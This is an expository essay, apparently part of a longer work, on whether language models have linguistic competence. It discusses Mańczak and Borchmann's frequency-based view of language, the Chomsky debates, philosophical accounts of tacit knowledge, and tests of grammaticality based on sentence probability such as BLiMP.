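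If so, the right comparison is with a model's internal workings, which Kallini and colleagues had examined. They ran GPT-2 on a sentence with a singular subject, copied in activations from the same sentence with a plural subject, and recorded where the copying changed the predicted marker. With the natural rule and both counting rules, information about number stayed at the subject's position through the early layers and then moved to the last position before the marker. GPT-2 thus solved the natural and unnatural tasks in essentially the same way, whereas Musso's subjects apparently did not. Layers of a network aren't regions of a brain, and this was one small model, but the result is a better argument for the critics than any of the perplexity results.

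## Why do others say that language is text and needs no deep structure?

*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) assumes that a language is the text its speakers produce, while critics of language models mostly take it to be something in speakers' heads. Łukasz Borchmann, an AI researcher at the software company Snowflake, takes this idea of language as text from Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), a Polish linguist who worked mainly on the history of European languages. If Mańczak was right, deep structure and innate grammar are inventions of linguists, and nobody should fault a model for lacking them.

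### Everything people say and write

Mańczak found it absurd that linguists claimed to study an invisible system when they spent their days reading texts. He defined language as the sum of everything people say and write, which includes only what Chomsky called performance.

Mańczak thought that frequency of use organizes this mass of text. Grammars describe the common patterns, which apply to large classes of words, and dictionaries list the rest. A rule differs from an exception only in being more frequent, and either can become the other over time, because an error that spreads far enough becomes the norm. In Classical Latin, for example, seventeen was *septendecim*, "seven-ten", but eighteen was *duodeviginti*, "two from twenty". Later speakers extended the additive pattern to eighteen, and Italian now has *diciotto*, "ten and eight".

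Mańczak also had a test for theories of grammar, which Borchmann quotes as "synthesis validates analysis". Chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make it from those two elements, so they would disregard a claim that it contains four. Mańczak wanted linguists to accept only the components they need to build sentences, and to prove their analysis by building some. In 1996 he complained that generative linguists still hadn't written a generative grammar of any actual language.

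Taken literally, the definition of language as text oddly makes every slip of the tongue part of English but excludes ordinary sentences that nobody has happened to say. Borchmann answers that frequent patterns serve as templates for new combinations. That seems sensible, but a template is an abstraction from text rather than a piece of text, and somebody has to work out which sentences it covers.

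### What frequency explains

One of Mańczak's favourite examples was the Latin verb *ambulare*, "to walk". He derived from it the everyday verbs French *aller*, Italian *andare* and Spanish *andar*, which have lost or changed several of its sounds in irregular ways. The same Latin verb also survives as a term for a horse's gait, in French *ambler*, Italian *ambiare* and Spanish *amblar*, and these forms are much more regular. On Mańczak's account, the everyday verb changed irregularly because people used it so often, whereas the riding term was rare enough to avoid such changes. Scholars dispute this derivation, and by Mańczak's own count they have proposed about sixty etymologies for the everyday verbs since the sixteenth century.

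*Irregular Sound Change due to Frequency in Germanic Languages* (Mańczak, 2010) supports the general claim with counts. Among the thousand most frequent French words, 99 show an irregular reduction of this kind, compared with nine in the second thousand, four in the third, and none in the sixth. Of the fifteen English words ending in "-ave", only "have" has lost the vowel of "save" and "cave". It is also by far the most frequent of them, with 24,456 occurrences in one count of magazine text.

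These figures are good evidence that frequent words wear down, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that rules are just the frequent patterns. The other fourteen words occur 2,241 times combined in the same count, and "have" is about eleven times as common as that. If frequency means the number of occurrences, which linguists call token frequency, then the pronunciation of "have" is the rule and the other fourteen words are exceptions. We get the right answer only if we count different words, fourteen against one, which linguists call type frequency. Borchmann presumably means type frequency when he describes grammar as covering large classes of words, but then somebody has to decide which words form a class before counting them.

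Children's mistakes raise a similar problem. Kodner and colleagues cite studies in which 5 to 10 percent of children's productions wrongly applied a regular pattern, as in "feeled" for "felt". In English, only 0.2 percent wrongly applied an irregular pattern, as in "wang" for "winged". Children overextend the regular pattern whether or not it is the most frequent one. According to Kodner and colleagues, neural networks as of 2023 still followed frequency too closely to make the same mistakes.

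Historical linguists have given Mańczak's work a mixed reception. Stachowski (2014), in *On Mańczak's Frequency and Analogy*, calls him one of Poland's most interesting linguists but finds his views on frequency hard to accept in their original form. Stachowski had studied the word for "what" in Yakut, a Turkic language, which has two accusative forms, *tugu* and *tuoγu*, and concluded that the longer one was newer. Mańczak expected the shorter forms to be newer. He found no fault in the steps of Stachowski's explanation, but rejected it because it didn't match what he knew from European languages. Kępińska, in *Frekwencja jako przyczyna zmian językowych. Na marginesie poglądów Witolda Mańczaka*, accepts frequency as one factor in language change but denies that it caused some of the changes he attributed to it, such as the loss of a final "-i" in infinitives. Mańczak also used his statistics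 to reject the standard view that the Romance languages come from Vulgar Latin.

Stachowski doubts that any linguist denies the influence of frequency altogether. But the history of *ambulare* is about how words change their shape, not how they combine into sentences, which is what deep structure was meant to explain. For sentences, Borchmann relies on another of Mańczak's examples.

### Five rules for one sentence

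The example is "Sincerity may frighten the boy", which Chomsky analysed in *Aspects*. Mańczak objected that Chomsky had needed ten pages for it, when five simple rules are enough to build the sentence. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Any noun can combine with a verb in the third person, provided that the two match in number.
2. "May" and a few other verbs combine with a bare infinitive, one that lacks "to". Grammars can list them all.
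3. Transitive verbs, including "frighten", take a noun. There are many of these, so grammars leave them to the dictionary.
4. Any noun can take an article under certain conditions, which grammars list.
5. The article goes before the noun, the infinitive goes after its verb, "etc."

Starting from "sincerity", rule 1 adds "may", rule 2 adds "frighten", rule 3 adds "boy" and rule 4 adds "the". Rule 5 puts the words in order. So the rules do build the sentence, but they also build these:

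| String | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|
| May frighten the boy sincerity | Rule 5 leaves the position of subjects and objects to the "etc." |
| The boy may frighten sincerity | Rule 3 accepts any noun |
| Sincerity may frighten the boy sleeps | "Boy" is a noun, so under rule 1 it can take a verb of its own |

A longer version of rule 5 would fix the word order. "The boy may frighten sincerity" is arguably strange because of its meaning, and Chomsky treated such sentences as borderline. The example with the sleeping boy is a more serious problem. To exclude it, the rules have to distinguish subjects from objects and match each noun to its verb. They also have to do this to exclude "The keys to the cabinet is missing", which the grammar would accept once it had a rule for prepositions, because "is" agrees with "cabinet". A linguist can supply the missing information with phrases or with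 links between words. Either method gives the grammar hierarchical structure, but the grammar still doesn't need a transformation.

The comparison with Chomsky's ten pages is also unfair. His phrase structure rules for the sentence take ten short lines, including the vocabulary. Much of the discussion that follows is about excluding strings such as "boy may frighten the sincerity" and defining "subject" and "object". Mańczak's rules are short partly because he relies on the lists in other people's grammars and dictionaries to do similar work. An even shorter grammar, with a single rule allowing any words in any order, would also build the sentence, so synthesis is a serious test only if the grammar must also avoid building things that aren't sentences.

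### Have language models passed Mańczak's test?

Language models usually pass this stricter test, and Borchmann considers them the "ultimate vindication" of Mańczak's approach. He argues that generative linguists never built a system that could write, while engineers did so by training networks to match the frequencies of tokens in text. The networks improve smoothly with more text, and nobody gave them a deep structure. He concludes that frequency is the main organizing force of language and that deep structure is unnecessary.

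The complaint about generative grammar has some merit. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, mentions a 1989 program that parsed sentences using Chomsky's government and binding theory, but programs of that kind don't write newspaper articles. The later steps in the argument are much weaker.

The comparison with chemistry fails at an important point. A chemical reaction conserves its elements, so whatever is in the water was already in the hydrogen and oxygen, but training a network offers no such guarantee. Engineers supply text, an architecture and a training objective, and training sets billions of parameters to values that nobody chose. Knowing what went in therefore isn't enough to know what the finished model contains. It may contain something like phrases, or something no linguist has thought of, and finding out requires examining the model itself. In Mańczak's terms, the synthesis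 has succeeded, but most of the analysis is still to be done. Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who does this analysis will in practice need the concepts of linguistic theory or have to reinvent them.

A network's success at matching frequencies also doesn't show that frequency organizes language. Suppose Chomsky was entirely right in 1965, and people produce every sentence by building a deep structure and transforming it. Their text would still contain some words and constructions more often than others. A network trained on it would still do better the more closely it matched those frequencies, and more text would still help. Both theories predict this success, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

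Besides, a model usually has no frequency to match. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens, and a training text of ten trillion tokens can contain at most one in a trillion of them. Most possible strings are nonsense, but many sensible ones will be missing too, and longer contexts are nearly always new. The model has to treat a new context as similar to others in its training text. Explaining which contexts count as similar, and in what respect, is much of the purpose of a theory of grammar.

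As for deep structure, language models show that a system can produce grammatical English without anyone writing transformations into it. This important result counts against anyone who thought it impossible, but it doesn't show that the trained system has no hierarchical structure, let alone that people have none. The psychological evidence against transformations is much older than language models. Müller recalls that psycholinguists once expected sentences with more transformations to be harder to process, and that by 1974 this prediction had failed.

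### What Borchmann concedes about counting

Borchmann's explanation of why modern models succeed makes his position more moderate than it first sounds. Early n-gram models, which were Markov models built by counting words, treated each word as an unrelated symbol, so seeing "Anna likes cats" didn't help them with "Lily loves dogs", which has no words in common with it. A later method called CBOW ("continuous bag of words") gave each word a vector, or list of numbers, and adjusted the vectors to predict a word from its neighbours. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cats" and "dogs", ended up with similar vectors. Transformers also adjust each word's vector to the rest of the sequence. Borchmann thinks this ability to represent relations lets a model generalize by analogy.

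This seems right, and it is a large concession. An n-gram model is the closest thing to a machine that runs on frequency alone, and it wasn't good enough. The system that worked forms abstract representations from text. Yet Borchmann recommends Mańczak's framework because it "discards abstractions that cannot be found in the textual record", even though the vector for "cats" isn't in the textual record any more than a noun phrase is.

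He could reply that the vectors, unlike an innate grammar, come entirely from text. That differs from Chomsky's view, but noun phrases might come from text as well. Both sides now accept that a successful system needs some abstract structure, but they still disagree about where it comes from and what kind it is.

Analogy doesn't remove the need for structure either. "John is eager to please" looks closely analogous to "John is easy to please", but a learner who relied on the resemblance would misunderstand who pleases whom. To find the right analogies, a model must represent relations that word order doesn't show. Experiments on models' internal states can test whether they do.

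### Distribution and use

The idea of deriving grammar from patterns in text is older than Chomsky's theory. One version came from his teacher, Zellig Harris, who in 1954 proposed describing a language by distribution, meaning the environments in which each of its elements occurs. "Oculist" shares nearly all its environments with "eye-doctor" but fewer with "lawyer", and Harris thought that such differences in distribution reflect differences in meaning. Word vectors are a numerical version of this idea. Müller says that parts of speech, and features such as case and gender, also came from distributional analysis, which scholars did by hand over centuries. If so, even the word "noun" in Mańczak's first rule summarizes a lot of analysis.

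Harris was mainly interested in where a word can occur, and Mańczak in how often it occurs. Harris also studied abstract relations between sentences alongside his distributional analysis. As the commentary in Inference notes, he introduced transformational rules before Chomsky did. He used them to connect types of sentence in which the same words occur together, such as actives and passives.

Usage-based linguists are closer to Mańczak, although he disagreed with them too. Joan Bybee, one of the best known, argued that when "I don't know" shrinks in rapid speech, ordinary phonetic processes are going further than usual. In a 2011 review of her work, Mańczak answered that French *ça*, from *cela*, was the only French word he knew of that had lost an "l" between vowels, so the loss could hardly be an ordinary phonetic process.

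A different disagreement matters more for assessing language models. Usage-based linguists explain how people learn grammar by general abilities such as categorization, whereas Mańczak thought linguists should not concern themselves with hypotheses about the brain. Borchmann accordingly wants to compare models with text first and with people only afterwards. Müller is surprised that some construction grammarians praise language models as theories of human language, because construction grammarians had always insisted that people learn language through contact with the world and with each other. He cites the linguist Wolfgang Klein, who said in 1986 that nobody could learn Chinese by sitting in a room and listening to it over loudspeakers.

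One can also share Borchmann's impatience with Chomskyan standards without defining language as text. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how well they conform to one theory of language. It concludes that if a model uses language well but doesn't fit minimalist syntax, the mismatch counts against minimalist syntax. This argument assumes only that the model uses language well, so it is easier to defend than Mańczak's definition, but it has no force against minimalists who claim to describe only people.

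### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Borchmann's paper seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but linguists have argued at length about Piantadosi's similar claim that language models refute Chomsky's approach. Borchmann cites him as an ally, and they agree that the models' success with text discredits generative theory. They disagree about what text is. Piantadosi's account treats text as evidence about language rather than the whole of it. He describes text as a "low-dimensional projection" of syntax and thought, from which a good learner can partly recover both. In his view, models predict well because they infer hidden structure, including hierarchy.

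Piantadosi's reason for calling models theories is that fitting parameters can amount to comparing theories. He imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and who therefore writes down a formula that covers both:

F(r, α) = α · 1/r + (1 − α) · 1/r²

If the measurements fit best when α is close to 0, the inverse-square law is the better theory. According to Piantadosi, training a language model also compares possible theories by how well they fit the data, but across a far larger set of them, so the trained model is the best theory found.

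Kodner and colleagues reply that the physicist already had two theories, and that the fitting only served to choose between them. They compare language models with neural networks that predict how three bodies move under each other's gravity, a problem for which no general formula exists. The networks are useful, but nobody thinks they replace the theory of gravitation. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, likewise predicted the planets' positions better at first than Copernicus's did. This is a good answer to anyone who treats prediction as the only test of a theory. However, Copernicus's theory did eventually predict better, and generative linguists will at some point have to compare their theory's predictions with those of language models.

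Their other argument is that two clocks can look and behave alike though one is digital and the other analogue. Similarly, a model that writes like a person needn't work like one. Chomsky's theories are about people, so a model's success can't directly show that they are false. This argument is weaker against a narrower point of Piantadosi's. Generative linguists had often argued that no learner could acquire a grammar without strong built-in constraints, and a single counterexample would refute that, however it worked. Engineers built none of the usual candidates into the models, such as binary branching or the island constraints, which limit what speakers can move out of a phrase to form a question. But Piantadosi acknowledges that the models had far more data than a child, so they don't refute the claim for learners with a child's data.

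Müller rejects both sides' descriptions of the models. He thinks linguists knew long before ChatGPT that Chomsky's main claims were wrong, but that the success of language models does make innate grammar less plausible. He also denies that a model is a theory of language, even a bad one, because a theory contains explicit statements that can turn out to be false and a trained network contains none. He compares the network to an artificial landscape in a laboratory, where water carves its own valleys. The result is one example of a river, but it contains no statement of the laws of flowing water.

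Müller doesn't accept every argument for this conclusion, though. Katzir and a co-author had argued that language models can't be a scientific theory because, among other things, they make no distinction between competence and performance. Müller answers that usage-based construction grammar also rejects the distinction and is still a theory, so the argument could at most show that a theory is wrong.

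Müller even says that a perfect replica of a human brain would be a masterpiece of engineering but not a theory of language. That seems correct, but the replica could still have linguistic competence, just as a Finnish speaker is competent in Finnish without being a theory of it.

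## What would it take for a language model to have a competence?

Whether an artificial replica of a brain would know Finnish depends on what counts as knowing Finnish. Philosophers and linguists have given several accounts of knowing a language, and a language model that has competence on one account may lack it on another.

### Competence as something only humans have

On the strictest account, competence is a state of the human language faculty. Bolhuis and colleagues come close to this when they describe human language as a computation in the mind. This definition rules out competence in language models without any experiment, but only because they aren't human, so we learn nothing else about them.

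Philip Resnik, one of the commentators whom Futrell and Mahowald answer, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their mechanisms to match ours. The aliens are also a good test of this definition, under which an alien who wrote better English than most of us would have no competence in English. We could accept that, but we would then need another word for what the alien has, and people would dispute whether language models have it too.

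Dropping the word "human" from the account makes it testable. A system would then have competence if it recursively built hierarchical structures that determine meaning. This is a claim about what happens inside the system, and how to establish such a claim is an old problem.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

A complicated set of equations describes how a cyclist rounds a corner, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses this example to ask why we should say that speakers know the rules of English, rather than just that the rules describe what they do.

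In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine pressed a similar point against Chomsky. Speakers can't state most of their grammar, so linguists have to infer it from what speakers say and accept. But different grammars can produce exactly the same sentences. Here are two:

```
Grammar A                       Grammar B
S  → NP will VP                 S  → X NP
VP → call NP                    X  → NP will call
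NP → the nurse, the doctor      NP → the nurse, the doctor
```

Both produce the same four sentences, but they group the words differently:

```
A:   [the nurse] will [call [the doctor]]
B:   [[the nurse] will call] [the doctor]
```

Nobody can tell from the four sentences which grammar a speaker has. More sentences help only for a while. "Call the doctor, the nurse will" suggests that "call the doctor" is a unit, as in grammar A, but someone could add a rule to grammar B that produces this sentence too, and the two grammars would again allow the same sentences. Linguists would rightly complain that the patched grammar is ugly, but Quine asked what makes the elegant grammar the one the speaker actually has. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks the same about language models. A model that writes "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" conforms to the rule that verbs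 agree with their subjects, but also to any other procedure with the same results.

### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans, in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981), answered Quine's kind of worry with a language small enough to list. It has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. Let's say that one name refers to John and another to Harry, and that one predicate means "is bald" and another "is happy". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about the debate that followed, compares three ways of writing down what a speaker of this language knows:

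- a list of the hundred sentences, with a meaning for each
- ten entries for names, ten for predicates, and a separate rule for combining them
- twenty entries and no separate rule, because each predicate's entry already says how to combine it with a name

All three give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker who uses the list and a speaker who combines entries will agree on what all hundred sentences mean, but they will learn them differently. If both hear John's name with each of the ten predicates, and then "is bald" with each of the other nine names, they have heard 19 sentences. The speaker who combines entries can now understand the other 81 without having heard them, while the speaker who uses the list has to learn them one at a time.

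They also lose the language differently. An injury that destroys the combiner's entry for John removes exactly the ten sentences about John. An injury to the list could remove any sentences, and they need not share a name. Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows an entry if a corresponding disposition underlies their use of the language. Learning and loss are then evidence about which dispositions the speaker has, and Quine's problem seemed to rule out such evidence.

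Martin Davies pointed out in 1987 that patterns of loss can be misleading. He imagined a speaker who stores the full list of sentences in a ten-by-ten grid that depends on two kinds of nutrient. If one kind supplies the rows, and each row holds the sentences about one person, then blocking the supply to John's row will wipe out all ten sentences about him. This looks like the combiner's loss, although only a shared nutrient supply connects the ten sentences.

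Davies therefore added a test of revision. If the combiner discovers that John's name really refers to Jack, all ten sentences change their meaning at once. In the grid, a correction to one sentence leaves the other nine as they were. Revision can even distinguish the two theories that combine entries. Suppose that every sentence comes to describe yesterday instead of today. A speaker with a separate combining rule needs to revise only that rule, but a speaker without one has to revise ten predicates. (Davies's title asked whether a 5 percent difference can matter, which is roughly the difference between 21 entries and 20.)

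*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that someone could invent another odd mechanism that also passes the revision test. That is probably true, but each further test makes it harder to invent a mechanism that happens to pass them all, and scientists usually have to settle for that.

### Is tacit knowledge really knowledge?

Evans thought that tacit knowledge differed from belief. A rat that has fallen ill from a food will avoid it, but its "belief" about the food can have no other effect. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn the family, or take tiny doses to build up resistance. Evans says tacit knowledge of a grammar is more like the rat's state because it is "exclusively manifested in speaking and understanding a language". The blog post concludes that tacit knowledge of a grammar isn't any form of knowledge.

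Waights Hickman defends a more demanding account in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*. She argues that speakers' competence consists partly in knowledge of meaning that they can use in reasoning. On this account, a language model would have to combine entries correctly and also be able to use what it knows about meaning as a reason for interpreting a sentence one way rather than another.

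Requiring more than tacit knowledge seems too strict for grammar. Chomsky never required speakers to have conscious access to their rules, and most people couldn't say why "John's easiness to please" is wrong. By that standard, most human speakers would lack grammatical competence too.

### Tacit knowledge in a neural network

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge. She places it between explicit knowledge, such as a rule in a program's database, and mere conformity to a rule. Her criteria come from a later version of Davies's account, published in 1990, which sets three conditions:

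1. The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common internal cause connects them.
3. The inputs that share the pattern also have some physical property in common, which triggers that cause.

Davies thought neural networks failed the third condition. A network represents a word by a pattern of activation that varies with context, so "coffee" has no single pattern that appears in both "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. Language models give similar inputs similar vectors, and she thinks this is enough to send those inputs through the same internal process.

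Similar vectors don't guarantee a common process, and Budding admits that one is hard to confirm directly. Her best evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who found where a model seemed to store facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, then changed the stored location from Paris to Rome. The model's answers changed for the targeted prompt and also for paraphrases of it. If the model had memorized each prompt separately, editing one should not have affected the others. This is much the same as Davies's revision test, and it is easier to run on a network than on a person.

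The experiment concerns facts rather than grammar. To show tacit knowledge of agreement, an experimenter would have to change the internal state that represents a subject as plural and find that the verb changes in many sentences with different words and constructions. Researchers have run experiments of this type. Evans's learning test can also be applied to models. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* cites a 2021 study of whether models can work out the part of speech of a new token and generalize from it, which a pure list couldn't do.

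Nobody could store English as a list, so the realistic alternative to a grammar is a patchwork of mechanisms, such as one for short subjects and another for a few common nouns. Tacit knowledge of a rule then depends on how many cases a single mechanism covers.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a score. (This is the computer scientist Adam Davies, not Martin.) Slightly simplified, their definition is:

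C = average of S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) )

Here x is an input, and do(z) means the experimenter sets certain properties to the values z. M is the model's answer after the experimenter changes its internal representation of those properties. G is the answer according to a diagram of what should affect what, and S measures how well the two answers agree, from 0 to 1. For example, the choice between "is" and "are" should depend on the number of the subject, but not on an aside such as "a genus of apes". A model gets a high score if its verb matches the subject's number regardless of the aside.

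They tried this on two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, using 14 tasks about word meaning, such as naming the kind of thing a laser is. By their definition, competence is a matter of degree, and a model can have it for one task but not another. Someone also has to draw the diagram, and if it relies on a disputed theory, the score does too.

### Knowing the form of a language and using it

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" couldn't, and that one can say "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of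 other people.

The division is based on brain research. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, listen to music or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, but some can still play chess and cope with complicated social situations. So in people, the two kinds of competence depend on different mechanisms.

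Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction between formal and functional competence to reject the common inferences that a system which writes well must think well, and that one which thinks badly must have a poor grasp of language. GPT-2 continued the words "The meaning of life is" with text that included "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The grammar is fine, but it is hard to say what the sentence means. They judged that the models of early 2024 were close to human level in formal competence in English, but patchy in functional competence. Models have since improved so much at reasoning that the judgment about functional competence is out of date.

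Formal competence is easier to establish than tacit knowledge because it does not depend on how a system gets its results. Someone who had memorized all hundred sentences of Evans's language would be formally competent in it.

### Grammar as a real pattern

A grammar might also be true of a system even if no part of the system corresponds to the grammar's rules. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* bases this view on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Dennett imagined aliens who can predict from atomic physics that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but who don't know that people have desires. Their predictions are perfect but enormously laborious, and they miss what any human observer can see, that the person wants coffee. Dennett counts an abstraction as real if it makes prediction this much simpler, even if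 a more detailed theory could do without it.

In a language model, the causes of a verb's form may be scattered across millions of parameters, but the simplest way to predict that form may still be to find the subject. Futrell and Mahowald say that if competence requires a circuit that implements a rule exactly, we won't find it in a brain either.

On this view, competence is something theorists infer to explain performance, in people as well as in models. This is a reply to critics such as Katzir, who say a model has only performance. Futrell and Mahowald add that one can distinguish competence from performance within a network, for example by separating the information its vectors contain from what a simple decoder extracts from them.

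Evans's lister is a difficult case for this account. The shortest description of the lister's hundred sentences uses about twenty entries, so the combining grammar is a real pattern in what the lister says. But the grammar leads to false predictions about how the lister learns and forgets, and Dennett's patterns are supposed to let us predict what would happen in other circumstances. One might therefore say that the grammar is a real pattern in the lister's language without being part of the lister's psychology.

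According to Futrell and Mahowald, Nefdt and Ladyman similarly ask in *The language of real patterns* whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether the account has things backwards. Their comparison is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Its simple rules produce complex patterns, including shapes that travel across the grid, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put a neat grammar on top of a messy network. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison. You presumably believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, but nobody expects to find a tidy mechanism in your brain for that belief. This reply deals with the complaint about direction, but it doesn't settle whether the patterns are in the language or in the head.

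Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that a model can capture what is possible in a language without showing how anyone produces it. Kepler's model of the solar system correctly implies that Venus must show phases like the moon's, although it doesn't describe forces. If a language model is like Kepler's, it could be a good guide to which sentences English allows and still not show what goes on in speakers' heads.

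### Models fitted to performance

The philosopher Gabe Dupre argued in 2021 that we may learn little about competence from a model fitted to performance, because the model can match what people write without separating their competence from the other things that affect their writing.

Suppose one community's grammar allows any number of centre-embedded clauses, each inside another, but its members lose track after two. In another community, the grammar itself stops at two. Their texts could be identical, and would then give a model trained on them no evidence of which grammar had produced them, however well it predicted the next word.

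In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) thinks it may be premature to dismiss language models on such grounds. Experimenters can control what a model learns from and how much text it gets, then intervene on its internal states to see which ones cause its answers. In the example, they could give the model sentences with three or four embedded clauses and check whether the mechanism that handles two also handles these. That would show which grammar the model had acquired, but not which community had the same grammar. Millière therefore says only that experiments with models can potentially constrain hypotheses about human competence, and he calls the available evidence tentative.

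Dupre's argument is a good reason not to infer competence from a close fit to text alone. But children also learn from what other people say, including their mistakes, so the argument doesn't give us reason to think that learning from performance can't produce competence.

### What each account would accept as evidence

Suppose that a model reliably writes "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". The accounts disagree about what else one would need to know:

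| Competence is ... | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| a state of the human language faculty | none is possible | the system is not human |
| tacit knowledge (Budding) | changing one internal state for "plural subject" changes the verb in many different sentences | the change affects only a few similar sentences |
| knowledge open to reasoning (Waights Hickman) | the model uses what it knows about meaning as a reason for its interpretation | it gets the right result but can't use that knowledge in reasoning |
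| formal competence (Mahowald and colleagues) | the model is right across many constructions, including rare ones | it makes errors of form that people don't make |
| a real pattern (Futrell and Mahowald) | "agree with the subject" is the simplest good predictor of its verbs, in new conditions too | "agree with the nearest noun" predicts them just as well |

Anyone who can give a model sentences can test its formal competence and do much of the work of finding real patterns. Tacit knowledge is harder to establish, because the most direct test is to change the model's internal states. Outside researchers can't do that without the model's parameters, so testing many of the best models for tacit knowledge is largely left to the companies that own them.

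## Can the probability of a sentence show whether a model knows its grammar?

In 1957 Chomsky argued that grammaticality can't be a matter of probability. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", were both extremely unlikely to be said, yet English speakers recognize only the first as a sentence. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) quotes his prediction that if word strings were ranked by how closely they approximate English statistically, there would be "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

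The prediction holds for GPT-2. In a lecture, Futrell (2026), in *What can language models tell us about language?*, gave approximate probabilities for four strings, which correspond to these surprisals:

| String | Grammatical? | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily | yes | 90 |
| Angrily dream thoughts sour flavorless | no | 93 |
| The ancient crustaceans expired | yes | 55 |
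| Snails died the old | no | 49 |

Chomsky's own sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," is no longer a good test, because linguists have quoted it so often that it must have become fairly probable. A similar sentence about flavorless thoughts is about eight times as probable as the same words in reverse order. But the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" is about two trillion times as probable as that grammatical sentence.

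### Comparing sentences in pairs

Researchers avoid this problem by comparing sentences that differ almost only in grammar. In Futrell's example, GPT-2 gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". The two sentences have the same length and nearly the same words, so neither length nor rare vocabulary can explain much of the difference. A single pair may still have quirks, so experimenters use thousands of pairs and report how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

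The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of about a thousand pairs, each devoted to one kind of contrast. These are examples of three such kinds:

```
These dogs like to jump            These dogs likes to jump
No nurse has ever complained       The nurse has ever complained
Whose car did you buy?             Whose did you buy car?
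```

A program generated the BLiMP sentences from templates, so some are odd, but usually both sentences in a pair are odd in the same way. The test needs only a model's probabilities, so it works on base models.

Some well-known examples of models failing at grammar are not minimal pairs. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, gave GPT-4 the words "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. It chose "are", which is ungrammatical. Katzir concluded that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to such models. But "are" is one of the most common verbs in English, and "destroys" is an unlikely verb for a little duck. Katzir intended this mismatch, to see whether the model would choose the grammatical word over the likelier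 one, as people do. A choice between "destroys" and "destroy", or between "is" and "are", would have tested agreement much better. GPT-4's answer shows that likelihood can outweigh grammar in a model's choice, but not that the model has no notion of grammar.

### Can a threshold separate good sentences from bad ones?

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected to using pairs of sentences at all. They argued that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and that people can tell without comparing it to another sentence. A speaker of English doesn't need to hear "These dogs like to jump" to know that "These dogs likes to jump" is wrong. On their view, experimenters who ask people about single sentences but compare a model's probabilities in pairs are holding the model to an easier standard. If surprisal carries information about grammaticality, they argued, there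 should be a threshold with the grammatical sentences below it and the ungrammatical ones above.

Leivada and her co-authors tested whether a surprisal threshold could separate good sentences from bad ones, using data from an earlier study. In that study, Hu and colleagues had reported nearly perfect results for two versions of GPT-3 when sentences were compared in pairs. When sentences were classified singly, even the best threshold was only 60 percent accurate for one model and 58 percent for the other, because the surprisals of good and bad sentences overlapped so much.

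No threshold on raw probability could separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings in general, however good the model. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than any given value above zero. But English has infinitely many grammatical sentences. So, as Hu and colleagues point out, if a model gives even one ungrammatical string a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than that string. Language models give every string a probability above zero, and they should, because people often write ungrammatical things and a useful model has to handle them.

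This argument leaves open whether a threshold could work for short sentences, or for a score that corrects for length. It also doesn't show why comparing pairs would work better.

### What people mean and how they say it

Hu and colleagues answer the question about pairs with a simple theory of where text comes from. A writer has a message to convey and usually puts it into words correctly, but sometimes makes a mistake. The probability of a string *s* is then a sum over everything the writer might have meant, with and without a mistake:

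P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here *m* is a message and P(m) is how often people want to convey it. *g* is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer slips, so P(g | m) is the chance of a correct or faulty wording for that message. P(s | m, g) is the chance that the writer then produces exactly the string *s*.

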